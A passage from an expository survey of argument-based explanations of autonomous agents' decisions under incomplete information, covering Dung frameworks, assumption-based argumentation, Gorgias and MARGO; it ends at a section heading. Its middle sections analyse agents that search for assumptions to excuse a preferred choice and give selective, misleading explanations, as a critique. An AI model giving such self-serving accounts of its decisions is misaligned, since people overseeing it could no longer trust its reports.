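# Argument-based explanations of autonomous agents' decisions under incomplete information

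## What an argument-based explanation is, and how missing facts enter it

An argument-based explanation of a decision gives the premises and rules from which the decision follows, usually along with objections and replies to them. The agents are programs and robots that choose their own actions, such as software that orders office supplies or a robot that carries medicine around a hospital. The methods come from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that has treated reasoning as building and comparing arguments since the late 1980s. They suit agents with incomplete information, which do not know whether some facts relevant to the decision are true, because an argument can explicitly include an unknown fact as a premise.

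### Goals, actions and the practical argument

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is meant to bring about, such as the medicine being on the ward. An action changes the state of the world, and its preconditions are what must be true before the agent can carry it out. For example, a robot can drive through a doorway only if the door is open. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's preconditions hold by the time the agent reaches it. An agent that is unsure whether a precondition will hold is therefore also unsure whether its sequence of actions is a plan.

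The simplest argument for an action has the form "I have goal G; action X brings about G; so I do X." Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, call this means-end reasoning, and give the example of going for a walk because one wants some fresh air. The form is not deductively valid, because a person can accept both premises and still rightly reject the conclusion if another action achieves G with fewer drawbacks, X ruins a second goal, or X is impossible. The argument is defeasible, meaning that the premises support the conclusion until further information defeats that support. Because such reasoning is open-ended, Girle and colleagues saw strong reason to let computers advise on decisions rather than make them, and to show users the reasoning so that they could second-guess it. An autonomous agent makes the decision itself, so people are left to second-guess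 it afterwards from whatever reasons the agent can give.

Missing facts enter through the second premise, "X brings about G", which is short for "X brings about G if P holds, and P does hold". Here P covers the preconditions of X and whatever else the outcome depends on. If the agent has observed P, or derived it from other observations, the argument is an ordinary one. Otherwise, the agent can still take P as true so that the conclusion follows, and P is then a hypothetical premise. Different writers call it an assumption, a supposition or, in work on abduction (reasoning back from a conclusion to hypotheses that would yield it), an abducible.

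### Arguments and attacks

An argument, in the technical sense, is a conclusion together with the premises and rules that lead to it. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) distinguishes strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption in its favour. One argument attacks another when it contradicts the other's conclusion, one of its premises, or a rule it uses.

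Their example illustrates all three kinds of attack. You believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, so you conclude that John was in London. Jan then reports that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks your premise that John was in the park. You answer that you saw John there yourself while jogging. His being in the park is now a conclusion you drew from what you saw, and Jan's report attacks that conclusion. You then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the step from "Jan says so" to "it is so", without showing where John was. Strict steps are immune to the second and third kinds of attack because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion, so an objection has to target a premise.

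Dung (1995) showed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* that one can settle a good deal without looking inside the arguments. His argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a relation specifying which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as dots and attacks as arrows. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The set is admissible if no member attacks itself or another member and the set defends all its members. The empty set is always admissible, so the interesting sets are the maximal ones, those that no larger admissible set contains. Dung called these preferred extensions and proved that every framework has at least one.

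Some frameworks have several preferred extensions. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other, and each alone forms a preferred extension. An argument holds credulously if it belongs to at least one preferred extension and sceptically if it belongs to all of them, so both arguments about Nixon hold credulously but not sceptically. Dung also defined a more cautious set, the grounded extension. In a finite framework, it can be built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those the set defends until there are none left to add. In the Nixon example, the grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked.

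### A hospital robot and a door that may be locked

In this invented example, a hospital robot must deliver medicine within 15 minutes and has the lesser goal of saving battery. It can take the lift or a corridor with a door. If the door is locked, the robot has to turn back.

| Route | Door unlocked | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 12 minutes, no battery saved | 12 minutes, no battery saved |
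| Corridor | 4 minutes, battery saved | 16 minutes, no battery saved |

Three arguments bear on the corridor:

- **A.** Take the corridor, because it meets the deadline and saves battery, assuming that the door is unlocked.
- **B.** Cleaners lock the door at night, and it is night, so the door is locked.
- **C.** According to the roster, the cleaners are off tonight.

B attacks A by contradicting its premise. C attacks B by removing the usual reason for thinking the door is locked, without proving that it is unlocked. Jan's friendship with John attacked his testimony in the same way.

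When all three arguments are included, B attacks A and C attacks B. {A} is not admissible because A does not attack B in return, and {B} is not admissible because B does not attack C. {C} is admissible because nothing attacks C, and {A, C} is admissible because C defends A by attacking B. No larger set is admissible, so {A, C} is the only preferred extension, and A holds both credulously and sceptically. {A, C} is also the grounded extension. The argument for the lift, that it takes 12 minutes whatever the state of the door, is also accepted because nothing attacks it. Both routes meet the deadline, but the corridor also saves battery, so the robot takes the corridor. The robot's explanation can include both the objection that the cleaners usually lock that door and the reply that they are off tonight.

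Without C, only B's attack on A remains. The admissible sets are the empty set and {B}, and A belongs to neither. The robot takes the lift because the cleaners lock the corridor door at night.

Now suppose the robot cannot read the roster. One option is to treat this as the case without C, where nothing contradicts B, so B stands. This fits Dung's remark that all reasoning with incomplete information rests on believing a defeasible statement only while there is no evidence against it. The robot takes the lift, which is sensible, but the explanation is poor because it gives "the door is locked" as the reason, and the robot does not know that.

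The other option is to represent the missing fact in the framework. C becomes a hypothetical premise, "the cleaners are off tonight", with a rival premise D, "the cleaners are at work tonight". C and D attack each other, C still attacks B, and B still attacks A. This gives two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B, D}. The argument for the corridor and the argument that the door is locked each hold credulously but not sceptically. The argument for the lift can be added to either set, so it holds sceptically.

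The formalism of assumption-based argumentation (ABA) makes this modelling choice visible. The designer writes down rules, marks some sentences as assumptions, and names one contrary for each assumption, which is the sentence that counts against it (Toni, 2014, *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*). An argument is a deduction from assumptions using the rules, and it attacks another argument if it proves the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. A fact is a rule without conditions, and nothing can attack it. The robot needs only two rules, "the corridor works if the door is unlocked" and "the door is locked if the cleaners are at work". "Unlocked" is an assumption with the contrary "locked", and "at work" is an assumption with the contrary "off". A legible roster adds the fact "off", which defeats "at work" and leaves "unlocked" standing. If the roster is illegible, the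 designer can make "off" an assumption too, with "at work" as its contrary, and the two rival extensions come back. If the designer does not, nothing attacks "at work" and the robot chooses the lift by default. So whether the robot's explanation shows that the robot did not know about the cleaners depends on which sentences the designer marked as assumptions beforehand.

In ABA every attack targets an assumption, so attacks on conclusions or inference steps have to be translated into attacks on an extra premise, such as "Nixon is a normal Quaker". Modgil and Prakken are wary of this kind of translation. They report arguments that recasting everything as deduction gives counterintuitive results, and see merit in modelling how people actually jump to defeasible conclusions. For explanations, though, the translation has a practical advantage. Argument B depends on the cleaners being at work,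 which a defeasible rule can leave unstated, but ABA makes this a separate premise that a program can print.

### Three responses to an unknown fact

An agent that cannot tell whether the door is locked can adopt the hypothetical premise that it is unlocked and take the corridor. It arrives in 4 minutes if the premise is true and misses the deadline by a minute if it is false. The explanation should then be that the corridor was the better route, provided that the door was unlocked.

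The designer decides how much an agent may assume. In Toni's opening example, someone out walking, probably without cutlery, wonders whether to grab a piece of lasagna. The thought "I may have a fork after all" is enough to answer the objection to eating, so the case for eating wins. When Toni writes the same example as ABA rules, no rule leads to "fork", so the case for eating loses. An argumentation framework checks whether each objection has a reply, not whether the reply is true or even likely. Toni advises reasoning credulously when a decision is required in all circumstances, and sceptically when the decision is so critical that an uncontroversial one, or none, is better. Late medicine can harm a patient and the robot has a safe alternative, so sceptical reasoning seems right here.

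A second response is to require that the decision hold in every completion, where a completion is one way of settling every unknown fact as true or false. The door gives two completions. The corridor meets the deadline in one of them and the lift in both, so the robot takes the lift, and its explanation no longer depends on the unknown fact: the lift arrives in time whether or not the door is locked. This caution has costs. The robot never saves battery by the corridor, even if the door is unlocked on nearly every night of the year. If the lift took 17 minutes, no route would meet the deadline in every completion, and the requirement would leave the robot without a decision. The number of completions also doubles with each unknown fact, so that ten independent facts give 1,024 of them. (Sceptical acceptance also favours the lift, but it is a different test. It compares sets of arguments,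 while completions are ways the facts might be.)

The third response is to find out whether the corridor is open. The robot might query a sensor on the door or message the cleaners' supervisor. If the answer takes *t* minutes, the robot can still fall back on the lift as long as *t* + 12 is at most 15, so it can wait up to three minutes. If the answer arrives in that time, the robot can use the corridor when it is open and meet the deadline either way, which neither of the other responses guarantees. The robot could also drive to the door and try it, but if the corridor is closed, the whole trip then takes 16 minutes and misses the deadline. Once the robot has an answer, the premise is an observation and can be presented as one in the explanation, which should perhaps also include the reason for the wait.

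### Why researchers wanted reasons as well as numbers

A decision theorist would object that this ignores how likely the door is to be locked. In classical decision theory, each uncertain event has a probability, each outcome has a utility (a number for how good it is), and the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the door is locked, *V* the utility of delivering on time, and *b* the utility of the battery saved, and let a late delivery have zero utility. The expected utility is then *V* for the lift and (1 − *p*)(*V* + *b*) for the corridor, so the corridor is better when *p* is below *b*/(*V* + *b*). If delivering the medicine on time is worth 19 times as much as the saved battery, the threshold is 1 in 20.

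The calculation is correct, and the objection is to its inputs. Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, a revised version of a 1991 keynote address, complained that nobody is clear what subjective probabilities represent, that pain or death has no objective utility, and that numerical methods cover only a small part of deciding. Somebody must first notice that there is a decision to take, work out the options and identify the relevant knowledge. Where statistics are scarce, they wrote, fine numerical distinctions can give "illusory precision". Their alternative labels each argument about an option as confirming, eliminating, supporting or opposing it. An option is "possible" if some argument supports it and none eliminates it, and "plausible" if, in addition, none opposes it. The corridor has A for it and B against it, so it is possible but not plausible.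 These rules depend only on whether an opposing argument exists, so C, which matters only because it discredits B, has no role in them, though it does in Dung's framework.

Fox and Krause had some evidence that dropping the numbers reduces accuracy only slightly. On the records of about 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions, a program made of simple rules diagnosed about 70 per cent correctly. This was roughly as accurate as a Bayesian program, and the rule-based program used half the available symptom data. A simulation by Chard, which they cite, found that symbolic and probabilistic systems differed only on uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 0.03 or less. That exception matters for the robot, because a door that is locked one night in fifty has a probability of 0.02 of being locked, and a locked door delays the medicine. These results concern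 accuracy. Fox and Krause also claimed that users understand arguments more easily than numbers, but they did not test this.

Fox and Krause did see early that autonomy makes the problem more serious, because an autonomous agent lacks the knowledgeable user whom designers of decision aids could rely on to supervise. They therefore wanted an agent that could raise questions as well as settle them, including the question of what it needed to know, which is the third response above.

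A quarter of a century after that keynote, *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "explainable agency" for an agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. For example, the passenger of a self-driving car wants to know why it took an unfamiliar turn, or a commander wants to know why a robot dropped a high-priority goal. According to the paper, such an agent has to explain how it chose its plan and over which alternatives, report what it then did, explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. To do this, it has to remember its own deliberation. If the hospital robot arrives after 16 minutes, it should be able to say not only that the door was locked, but also that it had assumed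 the door was unlocked, and why. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four demands. They proposed to judge future systems partly by whether people could predict the agent's behaviour after hearing its explanations.

### Explaining, justifying and rationalising

Explaining a decision means saying why the agent made it, while justifying it means showing that there was good reason to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) describes Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes, absurdly, that this is an efficient way to destroy them. His hatred and belief explain his action but don't justify it. The encyclopedia's later *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial observer would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes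 to favour it and acts on. If the roster was out of date and the door was locked after all, arguments A and C still explain why the robot took the corridor, but an observer who knew about the door would have sent it to the lift.

An explanation can thus be accurate even when the decision was bad, and a supervisor learns from it that the roster needs fixing. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) uses "justified" more narrowly, for an agent that follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms. Its example is a driver who runs red lights because a friend in the car has a ruptured appendix, and who later explains that saving a life was more important.

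All of this assumes that the argument shown is the one that led to the decision. A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision, not merely a plausible reason for it. A post hoc explanation is built by a separate process after the decision. If a trained neural network steers the robot into the corridor and another program then composes argument A, the explanation is post hoc, and A may have had no part in the decision. The network might simply favour routes that appeared often in its training data. Langley does not count such plausible rationalisations as explanations. He concludes that agents should make decisions by transparent means rather than with opaque policies learned from large training sets.

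*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explanations built on argumentation frameworks, leaves more room for post hoc methods. It calls an explanation intrinsic if the system itself reasons by argument, and it divides post hoc explanations into complete ones, which represent the system exactly, and approximate ones, which represent it inexactly. Of the 24 approaches in its overview table, nine are intrinsic, nine complete and six approximate, including both of those that explain neural networks. A complete translation is useful because, if a planner's solutions correspond one for one to the admissible sets of an argumentation framework, the arguments can never support a plan that the planner would reject. But only the answers have to match, and the planner may have reached its answer by a search that never compared two arguments. In that case the explanation correctly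 shows why the plan is a solution, but not how the planner came to choose it.

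## An office agent whose decision depends on an unknown fact

In *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, Kakas and Moraïtis (2003) use an office example to show how a software agent can decide by argument when it lacks some of the relevant facts. The agent does an office worker's job. A colleague asks it for an object it also needs, such as a projector, and the agent must either give the object away or keep it.

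### Rules, and rules about which rule wins

The agent's policy has three levels. At the bottom are rules about what to do. Above them are priorities that depend on people's roles, and above those are priorities that depend on the special context. An army works in a similar way: a soldier normally obeys an officer, but not if they are meeting socially at home or the officer has committed treason. In the office example, where "←" means "if" and ">" means "takes priority over", the policy is:

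- r1: give ← the colleague requests the object
- r2: keep ← the agent needs the object
- R1: r1 > r2 ← the colleague outranks the agent
- R2: r2 > r1 ← the colleague's department competes with the agent's
- C1: R1 > R2 ← the object is for a common project
- C2: R2 > R1 ← the agent's need is urgent

The levels make the policy easy to change. If the company decides that only a direct manager's request should outweigh an employee's need, the designer replaces R1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

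Whether one argument attacks another depends on their relative strength as well as on contradiction. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, each attacks the other unless the target includes a priority rule in its own favour and the attacker has no such rule. An argument for giving may therefore need R1 as well as r1 to counter an opposing argument. R1 and R2 also contradict each other, since they rank the same two rules in opposite orders, and C1 and C2 can in turn resolve that conflict.

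### How the verdict changes as facts arrive

Each row of the table below adds one fact to those above it. "Give" and "keep" mean that the conclusion holds sceptically, and "open" means that both conclusions hold credulously.

| Fact added | Case for giving | Case for keeping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague requests the object | r1 | none | Give |
| The agent needs it | r1 | r2 | Open |
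| The departments compete | r1 | r2, R2 | Keep |
| The colleague is a superior | r1, R1 | r2, R2 | Open |
| The object is for a common project | r1, R1, C1 | r2, R2 | Give |
| The agent's need is urgent | r1, R1, C1 | r2, R2, C2 | Open |

Kakas and Moraïtis work through most of this sequence, and the last row follows from their definitions. When the departments compete, R2 strengthens the case for keeping, and no priority rule strengthens the case for giving. Once the agent learns that the colleague is a superior, R1 strengthens the case for giving, and the two cases are balanced again.

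The common project resolves the conflict at the next priority level, through C1. R1 and C1 together form an argument that r1 outranks r2. R2 contradicts this ranking, but no rule counters C1, so any argument for keeping that relies on R2 can't be defended. Without R2, the argument for keeping is too weak to withstand r1 and R1, so giving is the only option left.

With the request and the need fixed, the other four facts can be true or false in 16 combinations. The outcome is "give" in five of them, "keep" in five and "open" in six. The combinations also show that the policy in symbols differs from the policy in words. Kakas and Moraïtis write that an employee who needs the object urgently would prefer to keep it, but C2 only strengthens R2, and R2 applies only if the departments compete. A superior from a friendly department therefore gets the projector however urgently the agent needs it.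 The company may want that, but a designer who read only the English sentence would not expect it.

### Refusing on a condition

Suppose the agent does not know whether the departments compete. It can use abduction to look for facts that would support a desired conclusion. The designer declares in advance which kinds of fact the agent may assume. To support a refusal, the agent can search these and find "our departments compete". Its explanation then includes competition as a hypothetical premise: "I refuse, on condition that we are competitors."

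Let *G* be a goal, here keeping the object, and let *T*₀ be the facts that the agent treats as beyond dispute. Let *S* be a set of assumable statements consistent with *T*₀. *S* is strong supporting information for *G* if *G* holds sceptically once the agent adds *S* to *T*₀, and weak supporting information if *G* then holds credulously.

The paper's prose does not quite match this definition. It has the agent unable to build an admissible argument for refusing when it does not know about the competition, because it cannot use R2. That is true if the colleague is known to be a superior. If the agent knows nothing about rank, r1 and r2 are equally strong, and refusal already holds credulously without any assumption. The effect of assuming competition therefore depends on what else the agent knows:

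| Known besides the request and the need | No assumption | Assume competition | Assume competition and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Open | Keep | Keep |
| The colleague is a superior | Give | Open | Keep |
| The colleague is a superior, and the project is common | Give | Give | Open |

If the agent knows nothing else, competition is strong support for refusing and settles an open question. If the agent knows that the request comes from a superior, competition is only weak support, because R1 still supports the request. For refusal to be the only acceptable answer, the agent must also assume urgency, so that C2 ranks R2 above R1. If the superior's request also concerns a common project, assuming competition alone has no effect, and assuming both competition and urgency only reopens the question.

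Under the definition, an assumption can count as weak supporting information even if it doesn't affect the verdict. If the agent knows nothing about rank or competition, refusal holds credulously whether or not the need is urgent. Urgency still counts, because refusal holds credulously after the agent adds it. An agent that followed the definition literally could say "I refuse, on condition that my need is urgent" even when urgency had no bearing on the verdict. A program that prints explanations should at least remove any assumption if the verdict is the same without it.

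### What the colleague can do with the answer

The conditional refusal is more useful to the colleague than a flat "no" because it identifies a fact to check. The colleague may already know the answer, having just moved to another department. Kakas and Moraïtis mention this kind of change as a reason an agent's information may be out of date.

But the sentence leaves out what follows if the condition is false. The agent should then give a superior the projector, but it may still refuse a colleague of unknown rank. The agent has computed this difference, so it could add "otherwise you may have it" in the first case or "otherwise I could decide either way" in the second.

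The explanation also omits missing facts that favour the colleague. When Kakas and Moraïtis's agent refuses a competitor, its refusal is sceptical only because the agent cannot prove that the colleague is a superior. R1 is not part of the argument, and the supporting information does not include rank. The agent therefore discloses its assumption that the departments compete, but not that it is treating the colleague's higher rank as false. A colleague who is a superior would not learn from the explanation that saying so could change the answer. The hospital robot had the same problem when it took the door to be locked because it could not read the roster. The office agent's omission, though, is one-sided, because the agent searches only for facts that help it refuse.

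### When the search becomes a search for an excuse

Kakas and Moraïtis write that the agent does this search if it "wants to find a way to refuse". It starts with the conclusion and then looks for an assumption to support it, as people do when they make excuses.

Their second example shows the danger more clearly. An agent has its own task when a superior from a competing department asks for help with a task from a common project. Under the agent's professional rules, which have the same structure as the office policy, it should help. But the agent also has a "personality", a second set of rules that ranks its motives using Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. This agent is selfish and puts its own achievement above helping others unless doing so would endanger the company, so its personality rules favour its own task.

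To resolve the conflict, the agent suspends the decision, searches for assumptions that would strengthen or weaken either verdict, and checks them if it can. Suppose one such assumption is "my own task is urgent". If it is true, C2 offsets C1 and the professional verdict becomes open. This leaves the personality verdict as the only firm one, so the agent does its own task. If the agent cannot check the assumption, Kakas and Moraïtis allow it to make the assumption anyway and offer it as an explanation if someone asks.

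The agent could instead weaken the other verdict by assuming that helping the superior would also serve its own achievement. That makes the personality verdict open, so the professional one prevails. (The paper's text mixes up the two tasks at this point, but this is the result its rules give.) Kakas and Moraïtis call such assumptions about motives "personal" and say they "do not need justification from the external world". So the same agent, knowing the same facts, can justify either decision by choosing which verdict to undermine, and the method does not determine that choice.

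"My task was urgent" is a faithful explanation in one sense, because the premise belongs to the argument that the agent used. But it leaves out why the agent adopted that premise rather than its opposite. Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next request would want a fuller explanation: "My professional rules favoured your task, but I preferred mine. I could not check whether mine was urgent, so I assumed it was."

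The search is limited to the designer's list of assumable facts, so the agent cannot use urgency as an excuse if the designer leaves "urgent" off the list. Assumptions must also be consistent with the known facts. This is a weak test, because the policy typically has no rules from which an assumable fact, or its negation, could follow. In practice, the agent can assume competition unless it has been explicitly told that there is none. Integrity constraints, which are rules about what cannot be true together, could limit the search further, but Kakas and Moraïtis leave them out to keep the presentation simple. One such constraint could prevent the agent from treating a member of its own department as a competitor.

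The third limit comes from the policy itself. When a superior on a common project requests the object, no assumption about competition or urgency makes refusal the only acceptable answer. But if the agent may assume both and knows neither to be false, it can always make refusal at least credulously acceptable. If it also needs the object and may act on a credulous conclusion, it can always find an excuse to refuse.

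The method does not assess whether an assumption is likely. Kakas and Moraïtis note that an agent may find several possible assumptions and need to compare them, but their paper does not cover how to do so. An agent that has competed with the other department for years and one that has never heard of any rivalry may both assume competition, and they will then give identical explanations.

Agents should still search for assumptions, because the same search can show them which question to ask. Kakas and Moraïtis have the agent check its assumptions before it falls back on unverified ones. MARGO, a purchasing agent, uses "suppositions" in a similar way, and some planners build whole plans that depend on assumptions. The bias comes from searching only for assumptions that support one side. The definition works equally well with giving as the goal, so the agent could run both searches and report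 both results: "If our departments compete, I should keep it. If they compete but you are my superior and this is for our common project, I should give it to you." This takes more computation but no new theory, and the colleague learns which facts would help and which would not.

### From the office example to Gorgias

Kakas and Moraïtis's framework became the basis of Gorgias, a program freely available since 2003. *GORGIAS* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2018) says the program can find further information under which "a desired option" would have an admissible argument. The paper leaves it to the human expert to say which combinations of circumstances are plausible, in the sense that they can occur at all. This would still allow explanations that rely on unlikely circumstances.

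Later versions warn the user about hypothetical premises. Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi, in *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, divide an explanation into the reasons for an option, the reasons for preferring it to others, and any assumptions to check. In one example, an assistant sorts social media posts for a user who wants political posts from her manager hidden if negative and marked as important if positive. A political post arrives from the manager, but the assistant has no information about its tone. When queried about hiding the post, Gorgias returns that option on the assumption that the post is negative, and prints a warning that this assumption "needs to be confirmed".

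The warning improves on the office agent, which could present its assumption as an explanation without checking it. But Gorgias was asked whether it could hide the post, and the printed explanation does not mention that, under the user's own policy, the opposite assumption supports marking the post as important. A user in a hurry might reasonably take "hide" as the program's recommendation, although the choice between hiding the post and marking it as important depends on the missing fact.

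Medica, a Gorgias application that decides who may see a patient's medical records, makes better use of the search for a desired result. It applies a country's law to the requester's role, the purpose of the request and circumstances such as the patient's consent. A requester who wants more access can ask what would be needed, and Medica then searches for missing information that would lead to that result. Somebody must confirm this information before Medica grants access, so an assumption such as "the patient consents" becomes a request for a document. Medica can also assume a purpose of access, and if nobody verifies the stated purpose, requesters may learn from Medica which purpose to claim.

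In medicine, the search can guide an examination. Kakas and colleagues describe an assistant for an eye clinic in which a patient's symptoms may fit both a first episode of uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, and a recurrence. The hypothetical premise that the patient has had uveitis before separates the two, and the receptionist or nurse can ask about it. GAID, a gynaecology assistant built on Gorgias, also suggests facts to investigate, such as whether the patient has had the HPV vaccine.

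Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues (2024), in *Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID)*, compared GAID's suggestions with a senior doctor's on 50 past cases. Average agreement was 0.563 at the stage of first suspicions and 0.685 at the next stage. The abstract gives 0.87 as the overall average, but with those two scores a three-stage average could not exceed 0.75, so the figure must describe the final stage. Agreement rose as facts came in, which makes sense for a system that reasons from incomplete information. However, the scoring was lenient. If the doctor suspected one disease and GAID listed that disease and ten others, GAID would score about 0.93, because the formula divides the number of extra suggestions by all 137 diseases in the system. The scores measure the diagnoses and do not show whether the explanations helped the doctor reach a better one.

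The newest descendant is a commercial platform on which people without programming skills can build such policies by answering questions in ordinary language. In *rAIson* (2026), Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, who belong to the start-up behind the platform, claim "absolute reliability" for its reasoning. They report that it handles several dozen options and several hundred rules, but report no test with users. Even if the claim is right, it covers only the step from premises to conclusion, so a program can follow R2 perfectly and still be wrong about whether the departments compete.

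Their own example shows how easily a hypothetical premise can be presented as fact. An agent negotiating a salary refuses an offer close to what it expected, unless yearly increases will bring the salary well above that level within two years. This is a forecast, since the employer may not keep to the plan. Gorgias lets a developer mark a premise as open to dispute or as an assumption, but the generated code treats the forecast as an ordinary fact. If the agent accepts the offer for that reason, its explanation will include the future pay rises without warning that they need to be confirmed.

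## A purchasing agent that argues from ranked goals

The office agent settles conflicts by ranking its rules, but a buyer needs to rank its goals, because few services are cheap, good and fast, and it has to decide what to give up. Morge's chapter *Arguing over Goals for Negotiation* describes MARGO, a program that makes such decisions by argument. Morge and colleagues built it for ArguGRID, a European research project on software agents that select, combine and negotiate for online services on behalf of their users.

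One of the project's examples was buying satellite images. Toni describes the buyer's trade-offs in *Assumption-based argumentation for selection and composition of services*. Optical sensors produce sharper images than radar but depend on the weather, while radar works in any weather but is limited in detecting shapes. One satellite costs $1,000 to programme in an emergency and $100 otherwise. A buyer tracking an oil spill needs a sharp image quickly, and the choice of sensor depends largely on whether the sky will be clear, which the buyer may not know.

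### From a goal back to a purchase

Morge reduces the purchase to four services. The buyer has three goals: "cheap" (a low price), "good" (high resolution) and "fast" (a short delivery time).

| Service | Price | Resolution | Delivery time | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | low | long | none |
| b | high | high | long | good |
| c | high | low | short | fast |
| d | low | low | short | cheap, fast |

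The buyer ranks the goal "fast" above the other two goals and has no preference between those two. It is not allowed to give up "fast". Morge calls the goals that an agent may not give up its reservation value.

The rule for the goal "fast" has three conditions: the agent chooses service x, x has a short delivery time, and the seller accepts. The rules for the other goals have the same form. The agent chooses before it knows the seller's reply, so the designer lists acceptance and refusal as statements that the agent may assume while it has no evidence against them. Morge calls these statements "presumptions", and they serve as hypothetical premises.

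MARGO builds an argument backwards. It starts with a goal, finds a rule that leads to it, and then looks for support for each of the rule's conditions. The delivery time of d is a known fact, so that branch ends there. No rule leads to "the agent chooses d" or "the seller accepts", so MARGO supposes both. The result is a tree with the goal at the top:

```
fast
 |
 +-- the agent chooses d            [supposed: the decision]
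 |
 +-- d has a short delivery time    [known fact]
 |
 +-- the seller accepts             [supposed: HYPOTHETICAL PREMISE]
```

Working backwards keeps both irrelevant facts and drawbacks out of the argument. For example, d has a low resolution, but the tree does not show this because the rule for fast does not include resolution.

Morge defines an argument as a tree of statements with four parts. The conclusion is the statement at the top, and the premises are the conditions directly below it. The presumptions are all the statements the agent supposes anywhere in the tree, and the sentences are all the statements in the tree. The smallest arguments are single known facts or supposed statements, and rules combine these into larger trees.

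This definition treats both the agent's decision and the unknown fact as presumptions. In the tree above, these are "the agent chooses d" and "the seller accepts". The agent can make the first true by choosing d, but it can't control the second. If a program prints the presumptions as a single list, users have to notice this difference themselves.

### How arguments compete

One argument attacks another if a sentence in the first is incompatible with a sentence in the second. The incompatible sentences can be conclusions, such as cheap and expensive, or sentences further down the tree. The argument for fast through c and the argument for fast through d have the same conclusion but attack each other because the agent can choose only one service. The supposition that the seller refuses and any argument for a purchase also attack each other.

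An attack succeeds unless its target is the stronger argument. Strength depends only on the goals that the two arguments support, and one argument is stronger only when those goals are incompatible and its own goal ranks higher. Morge states that the quality of the information behind an argument does not affect its strength. An argument is therefore just as strong if the seller accepts one offer in ten as if the seller accepts nine in ten. An earlier version of the program, described in *Documentation for MARGO* (Morge, 2007), let the designer rank beliefs by plausibility and decisions by credibility, as well as ranking the goals.

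### Dropping goals

No service meets all three goals, so MARGO looks for a smaller set of goals that it can reach. No service is both good and fast, because b, the only one with a high resolution, has a long delivery time. Service d is both cheap and fast, so MARGO chooses it and drops the goal of a good service, without ever considering dropping the goal of a fast one.

Morge's stated principle is that an agent should pursue higher-ranked goals at the expense of lower-ranked ones. The ranking does less work in the example than this suggests. Under the formal definition, one set of goals can be better than another only if it contains all of the other's goals and more. The set {good}, from b, and the set {cheap, fast}, from d, are then incomparable, even though fast outranks good. What rules out b is the reservation value. (The definition also has a second condition. Taken literally, it would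 stop {cheap, fast} from being better than {fast}, which contradicts the chapter's own example.)

According to Morge, a decision achieves a goal "for sure" if it supports the goal sceptically, meaning that all arguments for the goal, in every admissible set that contains one, use that decision. Service d achieves cheap for sure in this sense because no other service has a low price. But every argument for cheap includes the seller's acceptance, which is the unknown fact. The sets in which the seller refuses contain no argument for cheap, so they don't count, and "for sure" means "for sure, if the seller accepts". Sceptical acceptance usually requires membership of every preferred extension, and none of the buyer's goals would meet that requirement.

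The hypothetical premise is false in this example. The seller is another agent with its own goals, and it is not allowed to give up a high price, so it will refuse d. The buyer does not know this. It next makes what Morge calls a minimal concession by moving from d to c, which gives up the low price but keeps the short delivery time. Service c is the only one that both agents can accept, because no other service is both fast and expensive.

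The argument for c is the earlier tree with c in place of d, and the same hypothetical premise is now true. The tree omits the refusal of d and the buyer's preference for a lower price, so a user who sees only this tree could think that c was the agent's first choice. The rules also contain only "the seller accepts", without naming the service. If a designer recorded the refusal of d as "the seller refuses", it would count against c as well.

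### Goals made of smaller goals

The buyer's goals are all on one level, but MARGO can also split a main goal into subgoals. Morge's documentation illustrates this with a familiar moral dilemma. Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin, and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla keeps insulin in her house, and Hal could break in and take it.

The main goal is to make a moral decision. It splits into respect for life and respect for property, and respect for life splits into respect for Hal's life and respect for Carla's. At each level, a lower-ranked rule lets the agent meet the goal by achieving only one of its two parts. Respecting life is enough if the agent cannot respect both life and property, and respecting Hal's life is enough if it cannot respect both lives.

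Hal can save himself only by breaking in and can respect property only by leaving, so the agent drops the goal of respecting property. Carla is probably diabetic too, in which case breaking in respects her life only if she has ample supplies of insulin. Hal does not know whether she does, but the designer has marked "ample supplies" as something the agent may suppose. The agent therefore argues that Hal should break in because this respects both lives, provided that Carla has enough insulin.

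If the agent may not suppose that Carla has enough insulin, Hal should still break in under the rules. The agent leaves Carla's life out of its argument and relies on the lower-ranked rule, under which saving Hal's life is enough reason to break in. The hypothetical premise has no effect on the decision and only makes the justification more attractive. Someone who read the full argument would probably infer, wrongly, that Hal would have left if he had known that Carla was short of insulin. The office agent's appeal to urgency could be just as irrelevant, but here the irrelevant condition hides the agent's willingness to let Carla die.

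To find this out, a user would have to run the program again without the assumption.

### Translation into assumption-based argumentation

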